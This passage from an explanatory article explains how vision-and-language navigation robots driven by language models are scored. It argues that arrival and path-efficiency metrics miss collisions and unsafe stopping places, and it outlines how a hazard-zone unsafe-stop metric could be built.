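# Measuring the safety of language-model robot navigation: task completion and unsafe stopping

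## How language-model robots navigate and how their runs are scored

In vision-and-language navigation, a robot with a camera follows written directions, given in ordinary language, to reach a place. It looks around, picks one move from a short list, and repeats this from each new position until it decides that it has arrived. It has no map with the destination marked. In most research the robot exists only in simulation, and the literature calls the software that picks the moves an "agent". In recent systems the agent is often a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. Some of these models work from a text description of the camera image, while newer ones take in the image itself.

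A typical instruction is to go upstairs, pass a piano, go through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway and "wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." One attempt to follow an instruction is a run (called an "episode" in papers). A run ends when the robot issues the STOP action or reaches its step limit. Researchers then compare the robot's final position with the goal, and its path with the shortest one. Nearly every standard score is based on these two comparisons, which can miss danger along the way or at the stopping place.

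### Jumping between photographs, or moving freely

The instruction that mentions moose antlers comes from Room-to-Room, the dataset that *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used to define the task in its present form. The dataset uses 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, taken from viewpoints about 2.25 m apart. The simulator links two viewpoints if a robot could travel between them and they are no more than 5 m apart. Each building becomes a graph with 117 viewpoints on average, and the robot moves by jumping from one viewpoint to a neighbour. The routes take four to six jumps and cover about 10 m. Crowd workers wrote 21,567 instructions for them, averaging 29 words.

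Chen, Suhr and colleagues (2018), in *Touchdown*, took the task outdoors, into 29,641 Google Street View panoramas of New York. The robot there has four actions. FORWARD moves it to the next panorama in the direction it faces, LEFT and RIGHT turn it towards the next available street, and STOP ends the run. Workers wrote the 9,326 instructions while travelling the routes in Street View, and could not use street or shop names. (Touchdown is a teddy bear, which the full version of the task hides at the end of the route.)

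The second street-view dataset, Map2seq, covers the same part of Manhattan, but its writers worked from maps. Schumann and Riezler (2020), in *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem*, showed them a route with shops, churches and parks but no street names. A different worker then had to follow the text in Street View and finish within 25 m of the goal; 7,672 instructions passed. Each route has 35–45 nodes spaced ten metres apart, so it is roughly 400 m long, and includes at least three intersections. Map2seq is easier for a robot than Touchdown because the robot starts out facing the right way and the route is always the shortest, whereas in Touchdown the starting direction is random and a route can nearly circle back on itself.

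Moving on a graph removes most of the difficulty of moving. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) listed the assumptions it makes: the robot knows in advance which points connect, travels between them perfectly regardless of obstacles, and always knows exactly where it is. It can't get stuck on a chair, because no edge in the graph runs into one. They rebuilt the Room-to-Room routes in continuous space, in a version called R2R-CE, where the robot advances 0.25 m or turns 15 degrees at a time. An average route then takes about 56 actions instead of four to six jumps, and their best agent reached the goal in only about a third of runs in buildings new to it.

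Even there, the physics is limited. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes robots on the older graphs as "ghost-like" and offers a simulator in which a robot that hits an obstacle bounces off according to its mass and speed. The choice of simulator limits what researchers can score, since they can't count collisions in a simulator that doesn't model them.

### One decision, step by step

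*VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is now outdated in performance, but it clearly shows every part of the decision loop. It uses a language model without vision to navigate Street View, so everything the camera picks up has to reach the model as text.

Before the run starts, GPT-3 reads the instruction and lists the landmarks in it, 2.7 on average. At each node the program then cuts five views out of the panorama: straight ahead, and 45 and 90 degrees to either side. A second model, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, compares each view with the caption "picture of" followed by the landmark. Some landmarks get high CLIP scores almost everywhere, so the raw number is of little use, and VELMA standardises it:

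z = (CLIP score − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that landmark's scores over the roughly 20,000 panoramas in the training area. A landmark counts as visible when z exceeds 3.5. Schumann and colleagues picked that threshold by looking at a handful of examples. With a threshold of 3.0, a search for "Bank of America" returned an HSBC branch.

Fixed templates turn the result into sentences such as "There is a park on your left." If three or more streets leave the node, another template adds a sentence such as "There is a 4-way intersection." The number of streets comes from the graph, not from image recognition. The program appends these sentences to a prompt that already contains the task description, the instruction, and every earlier observation and action. The language model then predicts the next word, and VELMA takes the most probable of five permitted actions: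 forward, left, right, turn around or stop. The simulator carries out the action, and the loop repeats.

In one example, the instructions describe a blue bench on the robot's right, a right turn at the end of the block, a park on the left, and another right turn at the next intersection. The first observation places the bench on the left, and the model answers "turn around". Eight actions into the run, the robot has made its first right turn and passed the park. The prompt now ends with a four-way intersection and a blank, which the model should fill with "right". A full route takes about 40 decisions and 200 views, and each landmark usually appears in only one or two of the views.

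It is worth noticing how little of the street gets through. A truck enters the prompt only if the instruction mentions a truck.

Success also depends less on vision than one might expect. When Schumann and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the task and withheld all landmark sightings, it still completed 37.8% of Map2seq development routes, against 41.3% with them. On Touchdown the loss was larger, from 23.4% to 15.0%. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (Schumann and Riezler, 2022) tested an earlier non-LLM system in parts of Manhattan that it had not trained on, and found that images contributed very little there. Removing the input that gives the number of streets at each node cut the system's success on Map2seq from 30.3% to 7.1%, so a robot can apparently get far by counting intersections.

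### Why stopping is part of the task

In some navigation research before Room-to-Room, a run ended automatically once the robot came close enough to the goal. Anderson, Wu and colleagues instead required the robot to end the run itself, arguing that stopping at the right place shows that the robot has understood the instruction and frees it to do something else there.

In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, a working group on evaluation (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) argued that a robot must not "merely stumble upon the goal". They made a general recommendation to score the robot's position when it declares itself finished, with no credit for a better position earlier in the run. A robot that never makes this declaration fails, even if it is standing at the goal. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) kept the rule for robots that search for an object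 and called it "intentionality".

The STOP action is therefore a claim by the robot about where it is, and the claim can be wrong.

### The scores

**Navigation error (NE)** is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal, averaged over all runs. Room-to-Room measures this distance along its navigation graph. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng et al., 2026) defines it as a straight line. The two distances can differ greatly when a wall separates the robot from the goal, which is why the 2018 working group recommended using the shortest walkable path.

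**Success rate (SR)** is the share of runs that end close enough to the goal. With N runs, and dᵢ for the final distance in run i:

SR = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ < 3 m]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The three-metre tolerance comes from Room-to-Room and allows an error of about one viewpoint. Every Room-to-Room route starts at least 5 m from its goal, so a robot that never moves cannot succeed.

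**Oracle success rate (OSR)** replaces the final distance with the smallest distance at any moment of the run:

OSR = (1/N) Σ 1[minₜ dᵢ(t) < 3 m]

Oracle success rate (OSR) is the success rate (SR) the robot would have had if it had stopped at the best point on each path it took. A wide gap between OSR and SR means that the robot often reaches the goal but fails to recognise it.

**Success weighted by path length (SPL)** brings in efficiency. Let Sᵢ be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, ℓᵢ the shortest distance from start to goal, and pᵢ the distance the robot actually travelled:

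SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The working group recommended SPL as the main measure of navigation. In its examples, a robot scores 0.5 if it succeeds in half its runs by the shortest possible routes, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Readers cannot tell these robots apart from their SPL alone. Batra and colleagues list further faults. A robot that travels 30 m and stops just outside the tolerance gets zero, the same as one that never left the start. SPL does not penalize turning on the spot. Long routes also allow more deviation than short ones, so SPL figures from different datasets are not comparable.

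Street-view research has its own names for two metrics, both from Chen and colleagues. **Task completion (TC)** is the success rate, where a run succeeds if the robot stops at the goal node or one directly next to it. **Shortest-path distance (SPD)** is the average distance through the graph from the robot's last node to the goal, and lower is better.

**Key point accuracy (KPA)**, which Schumann and colleagues report for VELMA, looks at decisions along the way:

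KPA = correct decisions at key points / number of key points

The key points are the first step, every intersection on the reference route, and the target itself, where the correct decision is to stop.

A model can have a high KPA but a very low TC. With two worked examples in the prompt, the best LLaMA-2 model got 57.7% of key points right on Map2seq but completed only 3.2% of routes. Most of this gap comes from errors compounding over a route. If a route has six key points and the robot has an independent 58% chance of getting each one right, it gets all six right in about 4% of runs. Real errors are not independent. By the same calculation, GPT-4, with a KPA of 70.1%, would complete about 12% of six-point routes. It actually completed 23.1%, presumably because its mistakes cluster on the harder routes and because a robot can sometimes recover from a mistake.

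Two more scores compare the whole path with a reference path. **Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW)** pairs up the points of the two paths in order, adds up the distances between the pairs under the best pairing, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| · d))

DTW is that sum, |R| is the number of points on the reference path, and d is the success tolerance. Identical paths score 1. **Success weighted by edit distance (SED)**, from the Touchdown paper, gives a failed run zero. A successful run loses credit for each node insertion, deletion or substitution needed to turn its path into the reference path.

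### Scoring one run

Suppose a robot gets a Map2seq-style instruction, and the shortest route to the target is 400 m. The route has six key points: the first step, four intersections and the target. At one intersection the robot takes the wrong street and comes back. It then follows the rest of the route correctly but goes one node past the target before issuing STOP. It has travelled 500 m in total.

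One node is within the tolerance, so TC is 1. With TC as the test of success, SPL is 1 × 400/500 = 0.8. If a stop within the same one-node tolerance counts as the right decision at the target, the wrong street is the only mistake among six key decisions, and KPA is 5/6, or about 0.83. If only a stop at the exact node counts, KPA is 4/6. SPD is one node, around 10 m.

Now let the robot walk on for two more nodes before it stops.

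| Score | STOP one node past the target | STOP three nodes past the target |
|---|---|---|
| TC | 1 | 0 |
| SPL | 0.8 | 0 |
| KPA | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| SPD | about 10 m | about 30 m |

Walking an extra 20 m reduces TC and SPL to zero but changes KPA and SPD only modestly. The distance tolerance matters just as much, and a success rate means little without it. Under Room-to-Room's 3 m rule, the first run would also fail, with an SPL of zero, because the robot stopped 10 m from the goal.

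### Where performance stands in 2026

General-purpose models have become good at navigating simulated indoor spaces. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen frontier models a forward-facing camera and four actions (forward, left, right, STOP). The models had no map, depth sensor or position reading, and the researchers did not train them to navigate. Success rates on 100 runs of R2R-CE ranged from 38% to 83%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 highest and Claude Opus 5.5 just behind at 82.3%. Opus 5.5 rose to 88% when it could also use suggested waypoints and SLAM, software that builds a map and estimates the robot's position as it moves. A human tester succeeded on 94% of the same runs.

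For comparison, the first Room-to-Room model succeeded in 20.4% of test runs, on the easier graph version, where crowd workers reached 86.4%.

Models have become better at stopping in the right place. The 2017 model came within 3 m of the goal in 26.6% of runs and ended there in 20.4%, so it failed to stop there in almost a quarter of the runs that came close enough. Opus 5.5 with all its tools came within 3 m in 91.7% of runs and ended there in 88%, which reduces that share to about 4%. Zhou and colleagues examined 44 failed instruction-following runs by Opus 5.5 with only its camera and four actions, and attributed 15 to a wrong stopping place, the same number as to a wrong target or route. A model helped classify the failures and no human checked the classification, so these counts are approximate.

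Zhou and colleagues also ran 31 trials of their set-up on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, but did not give a success rate. The interface reports the movement the model requested, even if the robot moved differently, and the camera cannot see the robot's back half. In one failure, the robot turned too early and wedged its rear in a doorway. Wang and colleagues measured how much success rates drop between simulation and real robots, using ten real scenes and an older type of system. A single model that turned camera images directly into movements went from 61% success in simulation to 22% on a physical robot. A system that split the work between a route planner and a separate motion controller reached 51%.

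Street-view results look much worse, though the comparison is unfair in several ways. *CitySeeker* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced directions with needs such as "I am thirsty", so the robot has to work out what to look for as well as where it might be. The best model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ended within 50 m of the target in 21.1% of runs and at the exact node in 2.6%, compared with 30.1% and 5.7% for people. The 50 m tolerance is very generous (both stops in the table above would pass), and picking a random direction at every step scores 13.9%. But the models are at least a generation older than those that Zhou and colleagues tested, and the set-up deliberately gave them no memory from one step to the next. The six benchmarks on which the newer models did so well are all indoors, so those scores are weak evidence of how the same models would perform on a street.

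## The case for judging safety by arrival and efficiency

There is a reasonable case for using success rate and SPL to measure safety, although neither was designed for it. Anyone who proposes a new danger metric should be able to explain what it adds to the metrics navigation papers already report.

### Simple to compute and hard to dispute

Success rate and SPL need only positions and distances, which a simulator provides automatically, so nobody has to mark the dangerous parts of a map or judge how serious a near miss was.

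Anderson and colleagues, the working group that proposed SPL, wanted a single number with which to compare robots. They argued that a good measure should capture the most relevant aspects of performance while staying simple and interpretable. They hoped that common measures would bring rapid progress in navigation, as agreement on tasks and scoring had in computer vision. The group also considered harm, and its list of optional extra measures includes the number of "infractions", such as contact with obstacles.

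*SpaceVLN* (2026), which tests a navigation system on four benchmarks, follows earlier evaluations in using success rate and SPL as its primary metrics. The nine standard metrics that Wang and colleagues define in their survey cover distance, success, path length, resemblance to a reference path and finding the right object, but none covers harm.

Danger is also harder to define than arrival. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, compared two ways of detecting collisions in the R2R-CE simulator. One uses a flag that the simulator raises when an obstacle cuts a forward move short. The other, which some researchers use when they have no access to the flag, infers a collision when the robot tries to move forward and stays where it is. Of the runs in which the flag recorded a collision, the second method classified 78% to 88% as collision-free, depending on the navigation system,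 because the simulator usually lets a robot slide along a wall it has hit. Two papers using established methods could therefore report very different collision rates for the same robot on the same routes.

Arrival scores are less comparable than they look, though. Pham and colleagues also switched the sliding off, so a robot that hit a wall stayed put. Success rates for six systems fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, with OmniNav's dropping from 67.5% to 31.4%. Only three of the surveyed papers that report standard results state which setting they used.

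### Lost robots and long detours

The argument from convenience explains why researchers use these scores, but not why a high score should mean less danger. For that, the arrival view relies on exposure. Suppose that dangerous incidents happen at a constant average rate of λ per minute. The chance of at least one incident in a run lasting T minutes is then:

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

When this chance is small, it is close to λT, so a robot that takes twice as long runs roughly twice the risk. A lost robot keeps moving until it gives up or reaches its step limit, and it crosses streets it had no reason to cross.

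A higher success rate also leaves fewer runs that can end in an unplanned place. If a robot completes 95% of its runs, and every place that counts as the goal is safe to stand in, then at most 5% of runs can end in an unsafe stop. The worst accidents, such as a car running over the robot, tend to prevent arrival, so they lower the success rate without being tracked separately.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the exposure argument in *RT-Safe*. They tested eight models in a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while the model decides what to do. They multiplied each model's average response time by its average number of decisions per run, which gives a rough estimate of the time the robot spends waiting for answers. This estimate explained 93.4% of the variation between models in average collisions. Eight models make a small sample, and they differ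 in more than speed, but the result is what one would expect if exposure drives risk.

However, the exposure in this result is time, and SPL measures distance. In the same tests, Anthropic's Fable took 5.8 seconds to answer at medium reasoning effort and 51.9 seconds at a higher setting. On a route with 40 decisions, the robot would wait about four minutes in total at medium effort and about 35 minutes at the higher setting. If it took the shortest path both times, its SPL would be 1 in both cases.

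SPL also doesn't measure the exposure of robots that fail to reach their goal, which are the argument's main concern. A robot that stops short of its goal after 50 m and one that wanders for 2 km before running out of steps both score zero, because SPL penalises extra distance only in successful runs.

### How two safety surveys treat these scores

Two surveys of robot safety come close to the arrival view, although neither says that arrival is enough.

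The first is Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*. Their section on metrics gives formulas for success rate, SPL and two related scores, and then states that a safe system should score as high as possible on all four. One of the related scores is success weighted by episode length (SEL), which has the same form as SPL but counts actions instead of metres:

SEL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · aᵢ / max(bᵢ, aᵢ)

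Here aᵢ is the number of actions on the best path and bᵢ is the number the robot took. SEL therefore penalises turning on the spot, which SPL does not, but it still doesn't account for how long the robot takes to choose each action. The other score is the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets.

The claim makes more sense given that the survey describes safety in general as a model's ability to withstand perturbations, such as a misleading patch stuck to an object or a malicious instruction. A robot that still reaches its goal efficiently after someone disturbs its input has withstood the disturbance. In a street-view security study, *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?*, Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024) likewise measured harm by falls in TC and KPA and rises in SPD.

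A drop in these scores is good evidence that a disturbance has affected the robot, but much weaker evidence that anyone was in danger, since a disturbed robot may simply stop on the pavement. The survey's statement that a safe system will score high also doesn't imply that a high-scoring system is safe.

The second survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), covers models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. It lists SPL among its "behavioral safety metrics", along with collision rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SPL was not originally a safety metric, but argue that departures from the best path "often indicate navigation failures with safety implications", without giving a figure for how often.

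This seems plausible for many detours, since a robot that doubles back has probably misread something and may misread a traffic signal too. But some detours are deliberate and sensible. Suppose the shortest route is 400 m long and cuts across a busy road, while using a marked crossing would add 100 m. A robot that uses the crossing gets an SPL of 0.8, while one that crosses through traffic gets 1.

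Li and colleagues are more cautious about success rate, which they say is not a safety metric "per se". They want researchers to report it alongside safety metrics, because a robot that refuses every task would look perfect if judged on safety metrics alone. Showing whether a robot that avoids danger also does its job is probably the most defensible use of arrival scores in a safety evaluation.

### A stop in the road can count as arrival

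The exposure argument depends on a robot being somewhere safe once it has reached its goal. This is not always true, because the robot only has to stop within a set distance of the goal to succeed. Suppose the goal is a shop entrance on a narrow pavement, one metre from the kerb. Under the three-metre rule, the robot can stop up to two metres into the traffic lane and still succeed. Under CitySeeker's 50-metre tolerance, it could succeed even if it stopped in the middle of a nearby junction.

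In street-view navigation, TC also counts stopping at a point next to the goal as success, so a robot whose goal is just before an intersection can succeed by stopping inside the intersection. Even a stop at the exact goal point does not show whether a real robot would be on the pavement or in a lane.

In tests on a physical robot, Wang and colleagues measured how often it stopped within the tolerance but in the wrong place. They counted a run as a strict success only if the robot stopped within three metres of the target and in a place that fitted the instruction. If the instruction was to stop "once you are out the door", for example, a robot that stopped just inside the door would pass the usual test but fail the strict one. Their better system succeeded in 51% of runs by the usual test and 37% by the strict one, so more than a quarter of its successes by the usual test were stops in the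 wrong place.

Most of those places were presumably harmless. But a distance rule has the same difficulty at a doorway as at a kerb, because two places a short distance apart can differ in important ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that simulator studies have rarely examined the problem because a correct stopping place is hard to define precisely in simulation, whereas people can easily judge one in a real building. Arrival scores are easy to compute partly because nobody has to make this judgement.

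### Every failure scores zero

On 15 January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a food delivery robot stuck on the tracks. The robot had been there for at least 15 minutes, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*, and its operator, Coco, blamed a rare hardware failure. The OECD's incident record, *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), lists no injuries. In a letter to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Congressman Patronis (2026) noted that the robot was small relative to the train and that a similar collision could be far more severe.

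An arrival score counts this run as a failed delivery and gives it a zero. It would give the same zero if the robot had broken down on the pavement outside the restaurant. The cause of the failure doesn't affect the score either, so a hardware fault on a railway line and a wrong turn into a quiet courtyard both score zero.

Batra and colleagues objected in 2020 that SPL gives no credit for partial progress, so a robot that stops just outside the tolerance after 30 m gets the same zero as one that never moves. From a safety point of view, the robot that made progress may well be the worse of the two, because it has stopped somewhere nobody chose, while the other is still where its operator put it.

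SPD distinguishes between failed runs only by how far from the goal the robot stopped. A robot that stops on a level crossing 20 m from its goal gets a better SPD than one that waits on a pavement 40 m away.

The physical trials by Wang and colleagues show how much two systems' failures can differ. The researchers ran each system 100 times and ended a run as soon as the robot hit something, so every run with a collision presumably counts as a failure.

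| Runs out of 100 | Single model | Planner with separate controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 22 | 51 |
| Failed after a collision | 51 | 7 |
| Failed without a collision | 27 | 42 |

The second system failed about a third less often than the first (49 runs against 78), but it had 86% fewer collisions. Most of its failures were runs that ended in the wrong place, whereas most of the first system's were crashes. The comparison shows that a success rate can badly understate a difference in safety, even when it ranks the two systems correctly. It does not show which design is better, because the second system also had a laser scanner and a panoramic camera.

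Some researchers have started to separate failures by type. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) adds a fall rate and a stuck rate to five standard scores. A robot counts as stuck if it moves less than 0.2 m and turns less than 15 degrees over 50 steps. The stuck rate would distinguish the Miami robot from one that had only lost its way, but not from one that was stuck behind a sofa.

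### An arrival hides what happened on the way

A run that ends at the goal counts as a full success, whatever the robot did on the way. Success weighted by path length (SPL) lowers the score for a longer path but not for collisions.

In the clearest test of how much this matters, Xu and colleagues ran the eight models twice on the same 36 crowded routes. The simulated city froze whenever the model was computing in the first run, but kept moving in the second.

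| | City frozen while the model thinks | City keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Runs that reached the destination with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |

Collisions became twelve times as frequent, while the share of arrivals rose slightly. Most of the additional contact happened while the robot was waiting for the model's answer. The wait may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions used slightly different prompts, and the one for the moving city encouraged shorter moves when people were nearby. Whatever the cause, the success rate was a poor measure of safety here, because it rose even though the runs became far more dangerous.

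The city in these tests is deliberately crowded, and a collision can be as minor as a pedestrian brushing against a stationary robot. But contact is also common in empty buildings, where Pham and colleagues found it in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs.

### Two systems with the same completion rate

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems for its delivery robots and tests each on the same 100 routes. Each system completes 60 runs. In those runs, each stops 5 m from the goal on average and travels 25% further than necessary. In the 40 failed runs, each stops 60 m from the goal on average.

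Mean SPD is (60 × 5 + 40 × 60) / 100 = 27 m for both systems. If every completed run is 25% longer than the shortest route, SPL is 0.6 × 1/1.25 = 0.48 for both. The company then checks where each robot was at the end of each run.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 60% | 60% |
| Mean SPD | 27 m | 27 m |
| SPL | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Completed runs that ended in a hazard zone | 1 | 5 |
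| Failed runs that ended in a hazard zone | 3 | 15 |
| All runs that ended in a hazard zone | 4 | 20 |

If these rates hold in service and the company makes 50 deliveries a day, System A will leave a robot in a traffic lane or on a railway crossing about twice a day, and System B about ten times. The first three rows give the company no reason to prefer A, and they would give it a reason to prefer B if B had completed one more run.

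The numbers are invented, but Pham and colleagues' results include a similar pair of real systems, which differ in collisions rather than unsafe stops. On the same 1,839 indoor routes, ETPNav succeeded in 56.9% of runs with an SPL of 49.1 (out of 100), and StreamVLN succeeded in 56.0% with an SPL of 49.4. Obstacles cut short an average of 4.5 forward moves per run for ETPNav and 26.0 for StreamVLN.

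A robot that keeps pushing against the same wall adds to this count with every push, which could exaggerate the gap. If each unbroken series of such moves counts as one collision, ETPNav has 1.15 collisions per run and StreamVLN has 5.98, still about a fivefold difference. For every system tested, most contact happened in failed runs, which SPL scores as zero no matter how often the robot hit something.

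## The case for scoring where the robot stops, and how such a metric is built

A robot that crosses a traffic lane is in it for a few seconds, while one that ends its run there stays until somebody moves it. This is the main argument for scoring where the robot stops as well as its distance from the goal. The model also chooses where to issue STOP, so a stop in a traffic lane can be attributed to it more clearly than a collision, which a pedestrian can cause by walking into the robot.

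Current models nearly always end a run by issuing STOP. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra three times over the same 100 indoor routes, at the higher of two reasoning settings. The model issued STOP in 96 to 99 runs per round but succeeded in only 79, 81 and 84. In each round, at least a dozen runs therefore ended with a false signal of arrival.

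Most of the failed runs ended far from the goal. In each round, 10 to 13 ended at least 5 m away, and 5 to 8 of these were more than 10 m away. In one run, the instruction described a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. The robot found a fireplace and some pale seating, and reported that it had arrived while still 14.5 m from the goal. In another, it passed within 3 m of the goal, kept going, and stopped 12.3 m away beside a fire extinguisher. It completed each of these routes in the other two rounds.

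Such a mistake does little harm inside a house, but on a street, 14 m can separate a shop doorway from the middle of a junction. Dai and colleagues measured how often a capable model stops in the wrong place, but they did not score hazards, so their results do not show how often that place would be dangerous.

### What researchers already measure about stopping

Street-view researchers have long treated stopping as a separate problem. *Learning to Stop* (2020) concentrated on it, but still scored its results on Touchdown with TC, SPD and three measures of how well the path matched the reference or the instruction. Wen and colleagues excluded the stop from KPA by counting only intersections as key points. No street-view paper appears to report a danger score alongside TC, SPD and KPA.

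The closest published rule comes from driving. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for self-driving cars, defines a "stalling hazard" as a near-stop in a place where the car has no reason to stop:

stalling = (v < ε) and not ValidStop(B, t)

Here v is the car's speed, ε is a threshold of 0.1, and B is the car's outline at time t. A stop is valid if the car is in the area that a stop signal controls. Argus scores a stop by where the car is, as an unsafe-stop metric should, but it lists the places where stopping is allowed and treats everywhere else as a hazard. That suits a car, which drives on the road. A pavement robot can safely stand in most places it visits, so listing the places where it must not stand makes more sense.

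*I2O2I-Nav* (2026) sends robots from inside one building to inside another. To complete the task of leaving a building, the robot must cross a valid exit and then declare itself finished at a position on a list of allowed outdoor positions. An evaluator could turn this into a safety check by removing dangerous positions from the list. On the outdoor stretch, however, which is the one with traffic, the robot succeeds if it is inside the goal area at any moment, and the test doesn't check where it finishes.

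Two recent papers count stopping errors directly. *FireNav* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests robots in simulated homes, shops, restaurants and museums that are on fire, where smoke, glare and poor light degrade the camera image. Its method, also called FireNav, gives the navigation model extra features from an image-restoration network, and a small trained filter controls how much of them gets through. The paper's measures include the "false STOP" rate, calculated as a share of all test runs.

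| | Robot with simulated body and physics | Simplified movement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Degraded view | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Degraded view, with FireNav | 5.0% | 5.7% |

Bad visibility made false STOPs about four times as common, and FireNav removed most of the increase. Ding and colleagues never define a false STOP or relate it to the position of the fire, so these figures can't be read as measures of danger, even though the buildings are burning.

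A "false STOP" most naturally means any STOP issued away from the goal, but the other results make that reading less certain. With a clear view, 45.9% of runs with the simulated body failed. Collisions (10.3%), falls (1.9%), stuck robots (6.3%) and false STOPs (3.2%) can together explain at most 21.7%, so at least 24.2% of runs failed in some other way. Either those robots ran out of steps or time, or a false STOP means something narrower than a STOP in the wrong place. Under any reading, the false-STOP rate could include a robot that stops by mistake in a clear corridor but would exclude one that correctly stops at a goal beside a burning sofa. The benchmark fixes the location of every fire, so checking how close each robot ended up to the nearest flames would take little extra work.

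Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-LaViRA*, sorted the failures of a system that uses general-purpose models with no navigation training. The 1,800 trials came from six simulated benchmarks. In 319 trials (17.7%), the robot stopped early at a wrong target, on average after travelling 12 m and with 11 m left to the goal. In another 172 trials (9.6%), it reached the goal but moved on without stopping, and ended 3.7 m away on average. These two groups account for about 70% of all failures.

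The sorting rules used only success, the closest approach to the goal, the final distance from it and the path length. The 319 early stops are obvious candidates for unsafe stops, because each left the robot somewhere it had not been told to go. It is unknown how many of these early stops, or of the stops in successful runs, were in dangerous places.

Researchers have measured where robots stop and, in driving, whether a stop is in a permitted place. The unsafe-stop rate combines these two measurements for robots that follow instructions. Most of its steps have precedents, but no published benchmark appears to include them all. The numbers below are illustrative.

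### Marking the hazard zones

An evaluator first has to decide which parts of the map are dangerous for the robot to stop in. Maps are the easiest source of this information, because they already show roads, junctions and level crossings. Some simulators also provide labels. For example, the simulated city that Xu and colleagues used counts hazard interactions and traffic violations as well as collisions.

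Google photographs most streets from a car, so nearly every node in the street-view datasets Touchdown and Map2seq is in the roadway. If an evaluator counted every stop in a traffic lane as unsafe, almost every stop would be unsafe, including the correct ones. The evaluator can instead treat a node in the middle of a block as the pavement next to it, and label as hazards only the nodes inside junctions, on level crossings, or on roads with no pavement. Because nodes are about ten metres apart, the score can be used to distinguish a stop in a junction from a stop before it, but not a stop on the kerb from one just off it.

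Where maps and simulators have no labels, a model can supply them. Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, did this for a four-legged robot on Swiss hiking trails. A vision-language model (an older GPT-4 version) named the surfaces in view and gave each a risk from 0 to 1. A second model then estimated which surface each pixel belonged to. The risk of a pixel is the average of the surface risks, weighted by those probabilities:

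risk = Σ (risk of surface) × (probability that the pixel shows that surface)

Suppose a path has a risk of 0.1 and a lake has a risk of 1.0. A pixel that is 70% likely to be path and 30% likely to be lake gets a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.37. To turn a map of these risks into hazard zones, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off. This pixel counts as safe with a cut-off of 0.5 but as a hazard with a cut-off of 0.3.

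This method can fail even when the vision-language model recognizes an obstacle. On one hike, that model identified a fence in front of a construction area, but the second model did not mark it correctly in the image, and the robot walked into the fence.

The same project shows that hazard zones can change during a run. On a campus course, the researchers put up a sign warning of road work and telling walkers to keep off the path. The system raised its risk rating for the gravel path and rated the grass as the better route, then returned to its earlier ratings after a second sign announced the end of the work. A metric based on a fixed map would have scored a stop on that path as safe throughout. Evaluators therefore need hazard labels that match the conditions of each run, especially when tests include temporary works or fires.

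Model labels also need checking against human labels. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) compared risk scores from vision-language models with scores from human annotators, on 4,874 street images and on 2,968 street segments of 40 m. It measured both the average error and how far the models failed to flag dangerous places. The second measure matters more for a danger metric, because every stop in an unlabelled hazard looks safe. The questioning method makes such gaps worse, because the model gets a detailed question about a hazard only if it has confirmed the hazard in answer to a simpler one. A 40 m segment is also too long for scoring a stop, because it can contain both a wide pavement and a busy crossing.

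*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It studied a safety score that an off-the-shelf vision-language model produces by comparing images with a bank of captions. If the score tracked hazards, we would expect its shift before a collision to be strongest when a hazard was close. In the robot's-eye view, the average shift was −0.34 when the nearest hazard was close and −1.37 when it was far away. The paper did not test the difference statistically, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the result suggests that such a score may respond more to the general look of a scene than to the danger in it.

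Human labels also need to be checked, and simple percentage agreement can be misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 points, and each marks 35 as hazards. They both mark 20 of the same points, and each marks 15 that the other does not. They give the same label to 970 points, or 97%, but they agree on only 20 of the 50 points that at least one of them marked as a hazard.

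Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

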